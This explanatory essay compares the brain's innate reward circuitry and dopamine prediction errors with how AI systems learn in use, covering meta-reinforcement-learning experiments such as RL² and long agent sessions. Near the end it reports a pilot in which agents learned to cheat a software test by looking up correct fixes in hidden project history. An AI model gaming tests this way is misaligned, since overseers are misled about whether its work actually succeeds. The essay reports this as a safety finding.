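# Whether AI systems that learn in use have a counterpart to innate reward circuitry

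## How evolution steers human learning through reward, and the AI loops compared with it

A newborn's brain contains circuits that mark some events as good and others as bad, and these circuits steer what the person learns throughout life. Some AI systems now also keep learning after their developers finish training them. Does anything in those systems do the same job as these inborn circuits?

Innate reward circuitry consists of the genetically specified parts of the brain that mark events as good or bad and so steer what an animal learns. It links a slow outer loop to a fast inner loop. The outer loop is evolution, which changes a population's genes over many generations without any information about what one person learns on one afternoon. The inner loop is that person's own learning. AI systems have a similar pair of loops, in which developers train a system and the system then learns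 in use.

Genes cannot contain instructions about most of what a person will come to know, such as bakeries, bank accounts or chess. They can specify a set of detectors for events that tended to go with survival and reproduction in the past, and a rule that turns those detections into a teaching signal. This is why food and warmth feel good, and, less obviously, why play, exploration and company do too. A child who learns which shop sells pastries has learned something no ancestor could have passed on, partly because sugar reached the gut. Rewarding people only for surviving and reproducing, which is what natural selection selects for, would not have helped them learn. A researcher writing in the magazine Asterisk explains that such a reward would come far too late, since an animal that needed it in order to learn would already be dead or failing to mate.

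### Sensors for sugar, injury and hunger

Most of what researchers know about these detectors comes from rats and mice. Sugar is a well-studied case. The review *Learning of food preferences* describes experiments in which mice pressed a lever for sucrose that went straight into the stomach, so they could not taste it. The sugar activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain. (Dopamine is a chemical that neurons use to signal one another.) When the experimenters cut the branch of the vagus nerve that serves the liver, the dopamine response disappeared. The mice pressed the lever less but did not stop, so other routes must carry part of the signal.

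A second review, *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, traces the path from the gut through the vagus nerve to a relay in the brainstem. Mice given a choice between sugar and an equally sweet calorie-free sweetener came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. Silencing the vagal neurons kept them from developing this preference, but they still liked sweet things. So one inborn mechanism makes sweetness attractive from the start, and another trains the animal to tell sugar from a substitute.

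Signals of injury take another path, through the parabrachial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that contains what *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes as a general alarm system for threats. One of its outputs goes to the amygdala, where it helps the animal form a memory of what hurt it. Another goes to the dopamine neurons. *The parabrachial nucleus is a critical link* (Coizet, Dommett and colleagues, 2010) identified this relay, and the review *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes the direct nerve fibres that researchers found there by tracing. Dopamine neurons typically fire less for a moment after a painful stimulus.

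Hunger changes how much a reward is worth. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, studied the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, which are active when an animal needs food. Switching these neurons on in mice cut the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine neurons by about half. This did not by itself cause a surge of dopamine, but the dopamine response to food then grew. The response to cocaine shrank, and the response to a plastic tube did not grow. Switching the AgRP neurons off in hungry mice suppressed the response to food. The dopamine response to a new chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and became much larger once the mice had some experience of it. The effect of hunger on the value of food therefore seems to be innate, but the animal has to learn what food looks like.

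Dopamine neurons send long fibres to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions and receives connections from the cortex. Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues (2022) explain in *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons* that a burst of dopamine strengthens those connections. According to Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, the burst enlarges a synapse's receiving end only if it arrives within a few seconds after the neurons on both sides have fired. A reward therefore changes the connections that were in use just before it, and the change outlasts the reward.

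Brains use other teaching signals besides dopamine, and dopamine itself carries more than one. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each feeding its own compartment of the fly's learning centre.

### The reward prediction error

The firing of dopamine neurons tracks something closer to reward prediction error than to reward itself. This error is the difference between the reward received or now expected and the reward expected a moment before. Computer scientists had already developed a learning method based on this quantity, which they call the temporal-difference (TD) error.

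The method starts from a value, V(s), for each situation s. It is the sum of the rewards that the learner can expect from that point on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E means the average over what might happen, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A learner could check V(s) by waiting for all the later rewards to come in, but it would then have to remember for a long time which prediction needed correcting. The TD error avoids the wait by comparing two successive moments:

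δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the previous situation, s′ is the present one, and r is the reward that arrived in between. If δ is positive, things turned out better than expected, and the learner raises V(s) by a fraction α of δ. If δ is negative, it lowers V(s) in the same way.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.2. Let the value of the period before the light be 0, since at most moments of waiting the light doesn't come on next. The value after the juice is also 0, since nothing follows it.

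| | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, V(light) = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = +1 |
| After learning, V(light) = 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

On the first trial the juice produces an error of 1, which raises V(light) to 0.2. On the second trial the juice produces an error of 0.8, which raises V(light) to 0.36, and the light now produces an error of 0.18. After twenty trials V(light) is about 0.99, and nearly all of the positive error has moved from the juice to the light.

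Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much this way. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single neurons with the TD formula. The monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light, even though nothing happened in between to mark the moment. In a simulation with longer delays, a learner received cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward of 1 at step 60. Over repeated trials, its error signal likewise moved from step 60 back to the cue at step 10.

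The formula also explains an older puzzle called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound that experimenters later add to the light. The light already fully predicts the food, so δ is zero and the rat has no prediction error to learn from.

The animal learns V in the formula from experience, and V can assign value to anything the animal can perceive, including things that did not exist when its genes evolved. Only r has to come from another source. Genes can influence what an animal comes to pursue, without specifying any of it in advance, by building the sensors that produce r and a circuit that computes δ.

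A single number limits what a reward signal can convey. Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons respond similarly to apple and juice, and warned that an animal with no other information might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Other parts of the brain must therefore keep track of which reward the animal received. The neurons they recorded also gave little information about unpleasant events.

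### A hardwired circuit and a rival theory

The monkey recordings showed that dopamine resembles a TD error, but not how the brain computes one. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found a mechanism in mice. They first replaced natural reward with an artificial one: after the mouse smelled a certain odour, a pulse of light stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Over training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the expected pulse failed to come. These learned responses were about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. Meanwhile, D1 neurons in the striatum came to respond more strongly to the odour, but not to the dopamine itself, as V should.

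Campbell and colleagues then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had not had this training, using steady trains of pulses and ramps up and down. If D1 activity represents V, the formula predicts a burst of dopamine when the activity starts or jumps and a dip when it stops. They saw both. The circuit responds to its input with quick excitation and then slower inhibition, which amounts to subtracting the value a moment ago from the value now. The balance between excitation and inhibition sets γ, which they estimated at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much as one now. Estimates from two earlier studies were 0.56 and about 0.9.

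This is good evidence that the subtraction is in place before the animal learns anything with it. The experiments don't show where r normally comes from, because a laser supplied it. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist not involved in the work, said it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Another outside researcher, Kauê Costa, said the case would be stronger if the stimulation had changed what the mice chose to do.

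Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine carries a TD error. Vijay Mohan K. Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed a different model, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). In TD learning the animal keeps a running forecast of reward, whereas in ANCCR it waits for a significant event and then looks back to work out which earlier events tend to precede it. Even so, Namboodiri called the TD account the best-established view of fast dopamine activity when he spoke with Middlebrooks in *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine’s role* (2024).

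In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) from his laboratory taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed about 94 pairings to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed about 9, so both groups took about the same total time. The usual TD models treat α as a free setting and don't predict this, whereas ANCCR does. The result seems to count more against those models' account of α than against δ itself, since a TD learner could in principle adjust α to the spacing of rewards.

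But Naoshige Uchida, whose Harvard laboratory ran the D1 experiments, argues in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that ANCCR cannot naturally explain two findings. Dopamine jumps when experimenters teleport a mouse in virtual reality towards a reward and falls when they teleport it away. Dopamine also dips further when a missing reward was 90% likely than when it was 10% likely. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) adds a third finding, that extra rewards given without warning weakened a mouse's response to an established cue, but extra rewards with their own cue did not. This fits TD models and conflicts with ANCCR. The dispute is unresolved. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that this reading is premature, because mice may treat two cues for the same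 reward as interchangeable, which would protect the first cue's association.

The comparison with AI does not depend on which theory is correct. Uchida describes ANCCR as operating mainly when the animal detects an event it already knows to be significant. Both theories therefore require a brain that treats some events as significant without having learned to, and they differ in the learning rule that uses those events.

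### Byrnes's steering subsystem

Shame in front of a respected colleague is harder to explain than a taste for sugar, because the body has no sensor that detects colleagues. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed one of several accounts of how fixed circuits could respond to ideas that the animal had to learn.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at first and learns continuously. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the reward and other signals that train the learning subsystem. It also has its own sensory processing. For example, the superior colliculus uses built-in rules to detect motion, faces and threats before the cortex has learned to recognize faces.

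Perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, connect the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem. Each one takes in whatever the learning subsystem is currently representing and predicts one hardwired signal, such as goosebumps, tears or the overall goodness of a thought. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels cold downstairs and thinks of a sweater upstairs. Nothing pleasant happens during the thirty seconds on the stairs, but the person keeps walking because the steering subsystem accepts the learned prediction that the plan is good. Once the sweater is on, inborn circuits for warmth and touch override that prediction with their own value, which trains the predictor for next time. A predictor trained this way could eventually respond to thoughts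 of colleagues or status, although the steering subsystem represents neither.

The scheme resembles TD learning, but in standard TD learning each reward adds to the value of what is still to come, while Byrnes thinks the brain does something closer to replacing its guess with the correction when one arrives. He thinks this partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20.

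The evidence is suggestive at best, and even the sympathetic account in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that evolution put its species-specific rules there, but it also fits other theories that give those regions many specialised jobs. Songbirds match the mechanism more closely. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note it sings matches the memory. The urge to copy appears to be inborn, but the bird has to learn the song it tries to match.

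### The starting state of the brain

Evolution influenced learning through reward and also through the wiring that a brain has before experience changes it. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated this second influence with artificial neural networks. They trained each network in a population on a task, selected the ones that did best after training, and made the next generation by randomly changing copies of the selected networks' connections from before training. What a parent learned could therefore affect how many offspring it had but could not pass to them directly.

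After 4,000 generations of simulated evolution on a task of matching living things to their attributes, the untrained networks were no better at it than their untrained ancestors had been. But they learned much faster, reaching the target in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The journal's editors judged the evidence incomplete and questioned how far the method differs from earlier ones, and a small network is very different from a brain. Still, the experiment is a reason not to attribute everything that people reliably learn to reward. For an AI system, the closest thing to an inherited starting state is its weights at release.

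### Four ways an AI system can learn in use

Weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network responds. Developers of a large language model set its weights by training it to predict text and then giving it further training, which usually includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a rule called a reward function gives what the model does a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most models then go into service with frozen weights, which no longer change. Learning can still happen in four ways.

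In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its context, while its weights stay frozen. For example, a model given three complaints, each labelled with the right department, can usually route a fourth. What it learned does not carry over to a new conversation without those examples. In-context learning doesn't require a reward, although the text may contain praise, test results or scores.

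Agent memory makes some of this learning last. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents can save notes, files or other records in one session and read them in later ones. A coding agent might note that a project's tests fail unless a database is running. The next week, that note is loaded into the context window, the text the model can take in at once. The lesson is stored in the file, and the model itself stays the same. What carries over therefore depends on what gets written down, and in many systems the model decides that.

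Run-time weight updates change the network while it is in use, based on a signal the system can compute for itself, such as its error in predicting the text it is reading or a score it gives its own answers. When the signal is prediction error, the update is w ← w − η∇L, where w is the weights, L is the prediction error, ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that increases L fastest, and η is the step size. Learning from dopamine also uses errors, but of a different kind. The error in predicting text is large whenever the next words are surprising, whether the news is good or bad, while the sign of a TD error depends on the reward r. A system that learns only from errors in predicting text learns what tends to happen, but nothing in the update itself favours one outcome over another.

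Continual reinforcement learning repeatedly updates a model's weights to increase a reward measured in real use. Developers deploy the model and record its actions and their results. A reward function scores these records, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The new version then replaces the old one and produces the next batch of records. In outline, this is the closest of the four to learning through dopamine, but a company writes the reward function and can change it between rounds.

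People in the field use "continual learning" to mean any learning that continues while a system is deployed and persists, whether it is stored in text or in weights. In-context learning counts only if the text is saved.

### Four properties to test for

Innate reward has four properties that an AI counterpart could have or lack. They describe how innate reward works, not how well it works. Whether it promoted what evolution selects for is disputed.

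Innate reward follows a rule that is fixed before learning starts, built into the animal's sensors and the circuit that computes δ. The rule's output still varies with the animal's state, since the same food produces more dopamine in a hungry mouse than in a full one. An AI system has this property if the rule that scores its behaviour exists before the learning in question begins and does not change with what the system learns.

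Innate reward is tied to sensors outside the learned model. A mouse may have learned to expect sugar from a sweet drink, but the detector in its gut responds to what the gut actually contains. If Byrnes is right, learned guesses stand in for reward most of the time, and the senses correct them now and then. For an AI system, the outside sensor could be a program that runs the code the model wrote, or a record of what users did next, but not the model's rating of its own answer.

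Innate reward also causes lasting changes in the learner, because dopamine alters synapses in ways that shape behaviour long afterwards. Weight updates change an AI system in a similarly lasting way. Notes in a file are a borderline case, because they last but leave the network unchanged. A signal that tracks success inside a model with frozen weights, such as researchers have found in some language models, does not cause lasting change unless something stores its effect.

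Lastly, innate reward is hard, though not impossible, for the learner to alter. People cannot simply decide to find hunger pleasant. A calorie-free sweetener fools a sensor without altering the reward rule. Cocaine and amphetamine, however, bypass the sensors by prolonging dopamine's effect on the neurons that receive it. Rats with an electrode in the right pathway will also press a bar to stimulate themselves, often in preference to food and sex, but an experimenter has to implant the electrode.

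## Training the learner or designing its reward: meta-reinforcement learning experiments

Developers who want a system to keep learning after release can build a rule that scores events and let the scores train the system from then on, as evolution did. Or they can train a network in advance to be a good learner and release it with frozen weights, so that all its later learning happens in its temporary activity. In-context learning in language models works this way.

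Researchers experimented with both options before today's chatbots existed. Their work belongs to a field called meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer loop uses reward to improve an inner loop's ability to learn.

### RL²: a network trained to learn

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) wanted an agent that could learn a new task in a few tries, as animals do. They used ordinary, slow reinforcement learning to train a network to do the fast learning itself, instead of writing a fast learning algorithm by hand.

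The network is recurrent, so at each step it combines the new input with activations it kept from the step before. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes using its weights.

Training consists of many trials. For each trial the experimenters draw a new task at random from a large family, and the agent gets several attempts at it, called episodes. At every step the network receives the current situation s, its own last action a, the reward r that followed, and a flag d that marks the end of an episode. It then updates its activations h and uses them to choose the next action:

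h′ = f_w(h, s, a, r, d)

Here w is the network's weights. The activations carry over from one episode to the next and reset when a new task begins. The outer loop adjusts w to increase the total reward over a whole trial, with later rewards counting for less. Since the total covers every episode, an early attempt that earns nothing can still be worthwhile if it reveals something useful. The tasks differ, so no fixed behaviour scores well on all of them. The network has to use its past rewards to identify the current task.

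During training, the outer loop uses reward to change the network's weights, and the network also receives the same reward as an input. After training, the outer loop no longer changes the weights, but the network still receives the reward.

A simple gambling problem called a bandit shows what this means. The player faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown odds, and wants to win as often as possible. The smallest bandit that Duan and colleagues used had five arms, but two are enough here. Suppose that in every task one arm pays 1 on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, and that chance decides which is which. A well-trained network could manage with a single activation h that starts at 0. It adds 1 to h when the left arm pays or the right arm fails, and subtracts 1 when the right arm pays or the left arm fails. It pulls left if h is positive, right if h is negative, and either one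 if h is 0. Here is a run in which the right arm is the better one:

| Pull | h before | Arm | Payout | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left (by chance) | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | right | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | right | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | right | 1 | −2 |

The network switches after one failure on the left, but by the third pull it has enough evidence to stay on the right after one failure there. Over many such tasks, the network follows this rule without any change to its weights and wins 50% of first pulls, 82% of second pulls and 88% of fourth pulls, approaching the ceiling of 90%.

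Suppose that after training, the experimenters start to count each payout as a fine. The network keeps seeking payouts because its preference for 1 over 0 is in its weights. It uses the number it receives at run time only to learn which arm produces payouts. A learner that kept updating its weights on the experimenters' score would eventually stop seeking payouts.

In the experiments, the trained network did about as well on short bandit problems as methods designed by mathematicians. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, it earned 6.7 on average, matching the best of those methods, while random choice earned 5.0. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the 463.7 earned by a classic method called the Gittins index. Similarly, on random tasks with ten situations and five actions, the network beat every hand-designed method when it had 10 episodes but fell behind several of them when it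 had 100.

The outer loop seems to have been the weak point. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, it did as well as the index, so the network could represent a better learner than reinforcement learning had found.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the same approach and warns that the learning procedure inside the network can differ starkly from the one that trained it, including in how fast it learns and how it explores. Developers therefore cannot infer how such a network will learn just from knowing how they trained it.

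### Dopamine as the trainer of a second learner

Two years later, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at DeepMind, proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the brain contains a learner of this sort. They described the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as a recurrent network. They argued that dopamine strengthens connections after a reward and also, by slowly adjusting the network's connections over many related tasks, creates a second reinforcement learning algorithm that runs entirely in the network's activity. DeepMind (2018) summarised the proposal as a role for dopamine beyond learning the value of past actions.

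Part of the evidence is a simulation of a classic experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. A monkey repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hides food, and then gets a new pair. After enough pairs, the monkey needs only one try to learn which object hides the food. It stays with the object if it found food there and switches if it didn't. According to NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn*, the simulated network's accuracy improved in much the same pattern as the monkeys'. VentureBeat's *Google's DeepMind is using neural nets to explore dopamine's role in learning* reported that the network behaved the same with its weights frozen. It therefore did not need weight changes to learn about each new pair.

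This shows that the mechanism could produce the behaviour but, as NeuWrite West points out, not that monkeys use it. Showing that would take evidence that dopamine signals to the prefrontal cortex are necessary for learning how to learn. Neuroscientists have since looked for this kind of learning in real brains. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, locate it in a region at the base of the prefrontal cortex. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, connect it with changes in prefrontal activity.

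If Wang and colleagues are right, people have both things an outer loop can provide, an innate reward and a trained learner. Innate reward keeps changing their synapses for life, and one product of those changes is a faster learner that works through neural activity alone. When the faster learner goes wrong, dopamine can still retrain it. A language model with frozen weights also has a fast learner, but the process that trained it has stopped.

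### Searching for a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* what reward an outer loop should pass on. They distinguished fitness, which the outer loop selects for as evolution selects for reproductive success, from reward, which the agent learns from. Reinforcement learning usually treats the two as one. To search for good reward functions, the researchers let an agent learn from a candidate for a simulated lifetime and then measured its fitness. They repeated this for many candidates across a range of environments, and defined the best reward function as the one whose agents ended up fittest.

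That function often differs from fitness itself. Even in simple problems, a range of other reward functions produced fitter agents. Suppose, for example, that fitness is the number of meals eaten and that all the food is in closed boxes. An agent rewarded only for eating may wander for a long time before it happens to open a box. An agent also rewarded for opening boxes finds food early. Play and exploration may feel good for the same reason.

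Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively, which limited them to simple results such as a preference for certain objects. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, found a way to learn much richer reward functions. In their set-up, each lifetime begins with a new agent whose weights θ are random. The agent does not train on the task's own reward. It trains on an intrinsic reward, which a separate recurrent network with weights η produces:

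θ ← θ + α∇J_η(θ)

Here J_η(θ) is the agent's expected intrinsic reward in one episode, and each update moves θ a step of size α in the direction that raises it. The outer loop then adjusts η so that agents collect more of the task's reward over their lifetimes. To do this, it calculates how a small change in η would have altered the agent's updates, and so its later behaviour. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to trace in full, so Zheng and colleagues traced a limited number and estimated the rest of the lifetime's reward with a method based on the TD error. At the end of each lifetime, they discarded the agent and kept only η.

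The agents acted in small grid worlds. In one, a hidden goal stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes of a lifetime. Although nobody had programmed curiosity into the learned reward, it encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to return to it without exploring further. In another world, the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to punish agents for sticking with the better object, which helped them adapt faster.

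The reward network could do this because its input was the agent's whole history, including the task rewards so far. When Zheng and colleagues limited that input to the current moment, agents did much worse. The network's weights were fixed during testing, but its output still depended on what had happened to the agent, much as food is more rewarding to a mouse when it is hungry.

Zheng and colleagues then compared the learned reward with RL². Both had trained on the same family of tasks, so the comparison tests whether inheriting a reward or inheriting a learning procedure works better when conditions change.

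| What the experimenters changed | New agents trained on the learned reward | RL² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Began at random and eventually came close to RL² | Did well from the first episode |
| Reversed left and right, and up and down | Still learned the task | Did poorly |
| Added four diagonal moves | Still learned the task | Could not run |
| Replaced the agent's learning algorithm | Still learned the task | Could not run |

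The learned reward still worked after these changes because it scored what happened in the world, not which action the agent took. Zheng and colleagues describe it as knowledge of "what" to do, while RL² passes on knowledge of "how" to do it. Knowledge of "how" affects behaviour at once, but it depends on the body and controls used in outer-loop training. This problem was severe for evolution, because bodies grow, get injured and change between species.

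The test put RL² at some disadvantage because its training had never included reversed controls. If the experimenters had included them in the training tasks, the network might well have learned to check its controls first, but someone would have had to foresee the change. The experiments also used tiny worlds in which the goals never change, so they provide little evidence about how well a learned reward would work for an assistant with millions of users.

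### Rewards in a language model's context

Recent research on language models has mostly focused on training the learner rather than designing its reward. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed that some models can already learn from rewards without special training. They gave GPT-4.1 the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, they added it to the prompt, along with the word "Reward" and a score for each step. After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of the puzzles at least once. Independent attempts, with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, solved 49%.

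The scores seem to matter, because the results were much worse when Song and colleagues removed them and just asked for something different each time. But the prompt described the numbers as rewards, and in alternate rounds it included an instruction to improve on the best attempts. The model's tendency to go for higher numbers came from its training and these instructions, just as the bandit network's tendency to choose rewarding options came from its weights.

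In this experiment GPT-4.1 also scored each step by judging how likely it was to lead to 24. No outside sensor, such as the one in a mouse's gut, corrected mistaken scores. The method also worked with outside rewards in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments that awarded points for completed steps. There it beat the alternatives by about 20%.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied RL² to language models. They trained versions of Qwen3, an open model, on five games including Wordle, Minesweeper and blackjack. Each model had three attempts at each game, with the record of earlier attempts in its context, and its reward was the number of successful attempts. They then froze the weights and tested the models on two games not used in this training. The table gives the share of third attempts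 that succeeded for the version with 8 billion weights.

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| After training over three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model better at mazes but worse at using its earlier guesses in Mastermind. Training over several attempts improved both, and a version with 14 billion weights matched the much larger GPT-5.2. This training didn't include Mastermind, but text about the game was probably in the model's earlier training data, so it may not have been new to the model. Three attempts are also very few compared with a human career.

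Related projects report similar gains. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) adds written reflection between attempts and finds improvements of 11% to 19% over ordinary reinforcement learning on two puzzle games and a shopping task. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against other players, and its agents also adapted to opponents they had not faced in training.

### Training agents without resets

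An agent at work moves through a stream of different tasks rather than getting three tries at one puzzle, and what it leaves behind from one task affects the next. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) studied this by running tasks from standard tests one after another in a single session, without clearing the conversation or the agent's files. In GAIA2, the agent acts as an assistant on a simulated phone for up to 20 tasks in a row. In SWE-Bench Pro, it tries to fix up to 40 real software problems.

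GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were about as accurate without a fresh start for each task as with one, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. But all three explored less and reused their own earlier work, including its mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped fetching contacts at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more.

Froger and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, to handle such sessions. Each training example began with a saved session of at least about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), in which an earlier copy of the model had failed most of its tasks. From there the model worked through six new tasks, and the experimenters compared eight different continuations. The reward for task i was:

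R_i = 0.85 r_i + 0.15 × (average r of the later tasks)

Here r_i is the score on task i itself, and the last task's reward is just its own score. A careless script written during the second task could therefore lower that task's reward by hurting performance on the fifth. This is a limited version of the RL² objective, which counts all reward up to the end of a trial.

Training on the same tasks one at a time raised the model's average score by only 3%, from 0.537 to 0.555. The tasks were much harder after a long history, and training raised the score by 91%, from 0.232 to 0.443. The benefit extended to software problems, which were not part of this training. Working on them in one long session lowered the original model's score by 20.2 percentage points, compared with 21.9 points after training on single tasks and 6.0 points after training on sequences.

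The long histories produced most of this gain. A model trained on single tasks, each placed after a saved session, lost only 6.3 points. Working through six tasks in a row mainly made the agent more efficient, and counting the results of later tasks added only a small further gain. So the part of the method closest to RL² contributed least to accuracy, although a weight of 0.15 and a horizon of six tasks may have been too small to show its full effect.

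A failed pilot run shows why the learning in such sessions matters for safety. The experimenters had set up the software test incorrectly, and during the early tasks the agents learned to cheat by looking up the correct fixes in a hidden part of the project's history. By the third task they were succeeding 100% of the time, with no change to their weights. The agents never used the trick when each task started fresh, because the reset erased the discovery.

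### Byrnes's case against long learning with frozen weights

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of a steering subsystem makes innate reward central to the brain, argued in March 2026 that learning of this kind cannot go very far. He contrasts keeping track of new information, which language models do well, with building new knowledge, as a person does over 20 years in a profession.

Byrnes first made his argument about imitation. Suppose a language model is trained on a complete record of another program learning to play a video game, changing its own weights after its moves and improving over a million steps. Developers then freeze the language model's weights and ask it to continue the record. It can probably imitate the program at the level of skill it has seen. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce in its activations what the program achieves by changing its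 weights millions of times. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it. He has since extended the claim to meta-learning, which puts him at odds with the hopes behind RL² as well.

To illustrate the point, Byrnes imagines training a language model on data from which all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors, has been removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. A student could succeed after weeks of study because her brain changes as she reads, so a page that made no sense in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights would stay the same throughout.

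A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information can pass only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model works out what a matrix is in layer 40, the lower layers cannot use that result when they process a later page of a textbook. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A model with L layers can take at most L steps in such a chain, however long the textbook is.

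Critics replied that this limit disappears once the model writes. Each token it produces comes out of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens can take up to about T × L sequential steps. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of notes, that is a million steps instead of 100. The model could work out what a matrix is, write down a good explanation, and build on it later. One critic compared the model's stored representations of its notes to updated weights, since both change how it handles the next token. Reinforcement learning could then favour models that write notes they can use.

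Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook text, which the model still has to make sense of from scratch each time it produces a token. He doubted that any text could explain eigenvectors to it that quickly. The critic thought a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, and to try another when one failed. But he granted that models at the time were bad at this, and that developers might need other learning methods.

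The critics are right about the formal limit, and Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any computation by writing down the steps. They still disagree about whether training will produce a model that learns deeply in this way. The experiments on RL² give Byrnes some support. A recurrent network passes its activations from step to step, so it has no such limit on sequential steps, yet Duan and colleagues' network still fell behind on long problems. Reinforcement learning did not find the better learner that the network could represent.

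Byrnes also complains that many studies of in-context reinforcement learning confuse learning a skill with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend struggle with a video game and then wins quickly has learned how to win that game, not how to learn. Lin and colleagues partly met this objection by testing models on games that weren't in their training, and found larger gains in larger models. But neither their games nor Froger and colleagues' tasks required a model to build a new system of concepts. Nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

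The answer affects how much of an AI system's learning will happen without a reward to steer it. If Byrnes is right, learning new concepts on the job will require weight updates, and someone will have to write the update rule. The rule might use a reward or only the error in predicting text, but developers could at least choose the signal and monitor it. Learning with frozen weights would be limited to new combinations of ideas the model already had. Such learning can still do harm, since the agents that looked up the correct fixes needed no new concepts.

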